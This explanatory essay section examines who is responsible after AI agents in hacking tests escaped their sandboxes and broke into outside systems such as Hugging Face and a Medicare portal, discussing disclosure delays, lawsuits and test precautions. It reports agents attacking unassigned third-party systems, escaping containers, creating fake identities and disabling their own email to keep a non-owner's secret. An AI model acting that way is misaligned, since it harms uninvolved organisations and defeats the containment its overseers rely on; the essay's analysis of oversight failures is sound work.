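People at OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident and could have sent an email sooner, so the delay of at least 29 days had nothing to do with the unpredictability of machines. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had first wanted to understand the facts better. That might justify waiting a few days, but the agency could not protect its portal from a weakness it did not know about. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

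### Who accepted responsibility, and for what

Kwon began his testimony with an apology. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he told the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He accepted that OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner, but said the breaches themselves were accidental.

Late disclosure also occurred outside Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an incident involving its agents and a German wiki only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

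OpenAI accepted that its security and training had failed in the Hugging Face attack, but described the agents' actions as unintended. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The phrase "as if" leaves unclear how much of the blame Anthropic accepts and how much it thinks belongs to Irregular, but the statement gives the three organisations one company to ask for an explanation.

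*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, shows how blame can spread further when an agent's owner, user and developer are different people. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. One agent disabled its own email system to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. The person who made the request contributed to the damage, but so did the owner who let strangers give the agent orders, the developers of the software that gave it so much access, and the company that trained the model.

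Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack is easier to assign because OpenAI had almost all of these roles. It trained the models, gave them their tasks and ran the sandboxes. Other people made mistakes too, such as leaving login details exposed, but those mistakes do not excuse OpenAI.

#### The lawsuits

On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to prevent further hacking. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

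The group relies on a Californian law that took effect in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". A court in California therefore could not accept Matthias's argument in its simplest form. The group must still prove the rest of its case. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer crime law that applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission, or causes such access. The agents' written reasoning is not evidence that anybody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. The law on autonomy also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not the group that is suing.

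California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a separate case on 16 November over how OpenAI set up its tests. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). This is the stronger approach, because it depends on what people decided before the attack rather than what they knew during it. Bonta wants the court to require secure testing environments and monitoring, and to impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The total would be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted a great many violations.

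IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. In October, the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law.

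### Whether the tests were worth the risk

AI companies have good reason to test how well their models can hack, because releasing an untested model would put everyone's computers at risk. They have to remove the usual filters for at least some of the tests. Otherwise they would learn how good the filters were, not what a criminal could do by getting around them. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents deliberately, and defenders will be better prepared if somebody has measured what such groups can do.

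But this argument justifies only the risks that the tests require. A car company has to crash cars to learn how safe they are, but not on public roads. ExploitGym needed capable models and software for them to attack, but it did not need a route to Hugging Face. The organisations had not consented either, unlike the six colleagues who let a robot arm hit them in Ljubljana.

Perfect isolation might make the tests less useful, since agents often need to install software and, as Anthropic points out, internet access makes a test more realistic. These are reasons to accept some risk, but they do not explain why OpenAI left the run going on 27 June or why nobody checked Anthropic's connection. After the attack, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from the test environments and removed the software service. These changes show that stronger precautions were possible, although American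 courts generally do not treat later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, since that would discourage companies from making them.

Some precautions would also have taken little effort. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems they could attack. Instructions cannot replace a secure sandbox, because a model may ignore them, but telling an agent not to attack other people's computers should not make it worse at attacking its assigned target.

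Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, had similar trouble. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that the institute's agents created fake online identities to gain access to secure systems, and that some engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". The institute has no product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot explain every failure. Containing these agents is evidently difficult, but a precaution can be reasonable even if nobody in the industry takes it, and each new failure gives testers less reason to trust their usual methods.

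### How one incident changes the next

In September 2024, an earlier OpenAI model escaped its container to get an answer it needed for a test, though it stayed within the company's own systems, according to MyJoyOnline. By July 2026, METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. This record already made it hard for any of these companies to call an escape unforeseeable. After the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

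A company loses the excuse that it had no warning only if it knew, or should have known, about an earlier incident. Anthropic had no warning from Claude's first break-in, in April, because nobody noticed it until July. The Medicare breach happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI discovered the breach after that attack. But a company should not be able to keep this excuse by not reading its records. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look.

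Prompt disclosure also matters because, while one company keeps an incident secret, others may repeat it, believing it to be unlikely. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

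By 20 September, OpenAI had reason to expect that an agent might try to escape its sandbox. California alleges that one did so that day during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI reportedly detected the escape within minutes, but no automatic system stopped the run, which continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. If that account is right, OpenAI had foreseen this kind of act well enough to build an alarm for it, but had not made sure the alarm would stop the agent.
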